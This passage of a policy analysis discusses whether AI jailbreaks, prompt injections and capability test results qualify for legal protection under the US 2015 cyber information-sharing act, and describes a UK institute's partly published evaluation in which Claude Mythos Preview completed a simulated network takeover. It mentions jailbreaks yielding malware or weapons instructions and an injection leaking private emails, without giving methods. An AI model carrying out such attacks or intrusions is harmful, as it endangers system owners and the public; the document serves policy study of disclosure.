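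These protections are close to what members of a confidential AI exchange would want, but they apply only to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". A defensive measure is something that detects or blocks a threat, so a filter against prompt injection would probably count. Attacks and test results would be protected only if they qualify as indicators, which is much less certain.

The act's list of indicators includes security vulnerabilities and any "method of defeating a security control". A developer could argue that a model's trained refusals are a security control and that a jailbreak defeats them. But the act defines a security control as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system or its data, whereas a refusal to explain how to culture a pathogen protects people. The developer could reasonably answer that a jailbroken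 model has lost its integrity because it no longer does what its owner intended. Under the act, however, merely breaking a consumer product's terms of service is not a cybersecurity threat, and an ordinary subscriber who types in a jailbreak may have done no more than that.

The table applies the act's definitions to six kinds of material. No court appears to have ruled on any of the AI cases, so these are interpretations of the text, not settled law.

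| Material | Is it a cyber threat indicator? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An unpatched software flaw that a model found during a test | Yes | The act names security vulnerabilities |
| A prompt injection that makes an assistant reveal private emails | Very probably | It defeats a control that protects stored data |
| A jailbreak that makes a model write malware | Arguably | The malware threatens other systems, though the jailbreak alone may harm none |
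| A jailbreak that yields weapons instructions | Doubtful | The harm falls on people, not on an information system |
| A model's score on a hacking test | Doubtful | It describes what a tool can do, not a particular threat or flaw |
| A model's score on a biology test | Almost certainly not | It has nothing to do with cybersecurity |

The act therefore best protects information about patchable flaws, which open hosts can already handle under embargo. Companies have the most reason to want protection for findings about weapons, but the act protects those least.

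An AI company could also unintentionally fail to meet two of the act's conditions. Before sharing an indicator, it must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, and a jailbreak log may contain a customer's whole conversation. When it shares with the federal government, it is generally protected from lawsuits only if it uses the process run by the Department of Homeland Security. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, so a developer that emailed a vulnerability directly to CAISI might lose that protection while keeping some of the act's others.

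### Is the act still in force?

It was in early December 2026, with an expiry date of 11 December. Congress has kept it alive in short stretches:

- On 30 September 2025 the original ten-year term ran out, and the act lapsed during a government shutdown.
- On 12 November 2025 Congress restored it until 30 January 2026.
- On 3 February 2026, after a second short lapse, Trump signed an extension to 30 September, backdated to the first expiry.
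- In September 2026 a stopgap funding bill carried it to 11 December.

The February 2026 extension changed only the expiry date, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026). The act's definitions therefore still date from 2015, before chatbots were a common concern.

A longer renewal has stalled in the Senate. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that the House version of the annual defence bill contains a ten-year extension and the Senate version does not. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, won't support an extension without provisions to stop what he regards as threats to free speech by the agency CISA. The administration's cyber officials want an extension with no other changes, while 35 business associations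 support the House version. Section 1706 of that version would also update federal information-sharing procedures and define AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Defining AI wouldn't by itself make a jailbreak count as an indicator under the act.

All three extensions came attached to funding bills, so the next one might too. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reported in early December that negotiators were discussing another stopgap funding bill that would run into late March.

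It is hard to say how much harm a lapse does. According to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026), the first lapse had a limited effect on sharing. Companies may have carried on because they expected Congress to restore the act. If so, a lapse that looked permanent would do more harm. Backdating helps with what companies shared during the gap, but a lawyer deciding whether to approve a message in October 2025 couldn't have counted on it. The associations quoted by Federal News Network said the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle depends on the act. They were lobbying for renewal at the time, but the claim is plausible because the programme is built on companies' reports of their own flaws.

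### What the public learned about Claude Mythos Preview

Legal protection helps findings reach the government, but someone then has to decide how much of them the public should see. The UK institute's April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was only partly made public. Anthropic had released the model only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

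The institute published figures for the main results. On its expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete a year earlier, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. It was also tested on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to complete control, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in three of its ten attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

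The published results also included the main reasons for caution. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had a way in, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to finish a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

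Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, though the published figures let a reader calculate the uncertainty. If three out of ten succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. The finding that the model can do the task at all is much firmer than any estimate of how often it succeeds.

The summary left out the material that an attacker could use, including transcripts of the successful attacks, the code that the model wrote, and the full list of weaknesses in the simulated network. It also covers only cyberattacks, so it contains no information about Mythos Preview's knowledge of biological or chemical weapons.

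This division follows the logic of the Forum's reporting tiers, in that the score and its limits are public and the working method is private. The omissions also keep the test usable for later models. An outsider can't tell which reason mattered more to the institute, but either would justify withholding the same material.

The published part gave companies with small security teams enough to act on. They learned that an AI system could get through a network like theirs without help, and they didn't need a transcript to respond sensibly by installing updates, restricting access and keeping logs. The published part was less useful to other developers. They could see that a competitor's model had passed a threshold, but not which kinds of training or tools had brought it there, which they would need to know to predict when their own models will pass it.

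The summary is more persuasive than a developer's own announcement because Anthropic didn't write it. The institute still depends on Anthropic and its rivals for early access, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. But it published a result that many people found alarming, which is some evidence of independence.

### Dependence on political will

A government channel can close or go quiet when ministers lose interest, and CAISSI's past year illustrates the risk. Independent en Español reports that the centre appointed a director in April and dismissed him within days, that his replacement resigned after a few months, and that the head of its parent institute has filled in since. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its AI safety reports.

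PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by The Information, said that three senior officials would move there and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress a finding to please the technology industry.

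A White House official told The Information that the move was necessary because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Others think the centre could gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support. This counts in the centre's favour, because a company that expected automatic approval would have little reason to want a better-equipped examiner.

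These answers don't address the silence, since a centre in the White House could still publish summaries like the one on Mythos Preview. The administration also hasn't published its testing rules. In June Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before other trusted partners get it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finalised the framework in August but hadn't released it. A few details may be worth protecting, such as the exact test score that triggers extra scrutiny, but the rest is procedure that the administration could safely publish.

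### Foreign and open-source developers

The five companies with US testing agreements are all American or, in Google DeepMind's case, American-owned. China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral have no such agreement, although the jailbreaks of 2025 affected products from both. CAISI's mandate includes examining some foreign models as a threat, and covers "adversary" systems, hidden backdoors and malign foreign influence. The centre has assessed GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

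Officials have a fair reason to exclude developers in rival states from these channels. A government that suspects that a model contains a backdoor can't very well warn its developer in confidence, and it won't share classified knowledge about weapons with a company in a rival state. The reason is weaker for an ordinary jailbreak. If the same prompt works on an American model and a Chinese one, people anywhere can misuse whichever one isn't fixed. A neutral coordinator can warn both developers, as the CERT Coordination Center did in 2025.

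The government doesn't need an open developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download, so the developer has little to bargain with and may first hear of a finding when the public does. Early access is also less useful if the developer won't delay releasing the weights. A delay of a few weeks would be most valuable for open models, because no one can repair the copies after release. Neither the US agreements nor the June order seems to give small open developers a way to get their models tested before release.

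### Fear of regulators

A company that reports its own failure to one part of a government may worry about who else will read the report. The 2015 act addresses this worry for cyber threat indicators by restricting their use in regulation. More recently, however, the Department of Homeland Security has replaced a council in which executives could discuss incidents without antitrust or regulatory exposure, and the new council's charter omits that protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, the security chief of the health sector's sharing centre, said that industry leaders had relied on the protection to speak candidly.

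US officials reply that nobody is regulating. CAISSI presents itself as industry's main point of contact in government, its agreements are voluntary, and the June order rules out mandatory licensing of new models. Six technology companies also signed an accord with the White House on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes their promises of audits and third-party evaluations. The president called this self-policing.

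Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, thinks voluntary testing is not enough. In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, he argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The bill he and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) each powerful new model, along with information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to review the model, and the review could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

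Mandatory review would fix some of the weaknesses of the voluntary channels, since a developer couldn't withhold a model that worried it. It would also make companies less willing to admit problems. At present, a developer loses nothing by telling CAISSI that it doesn't understand why a safeguard failed. Under the bill, the same admission to the NSA might delay a product by a month or two. The testers would then have to rely on what they could find for themselves, which would be reasonable if they had enough staff. A centre with $10 million a year almost certainly doesn't, and that may be one reason the bill gives the job to the NSA.
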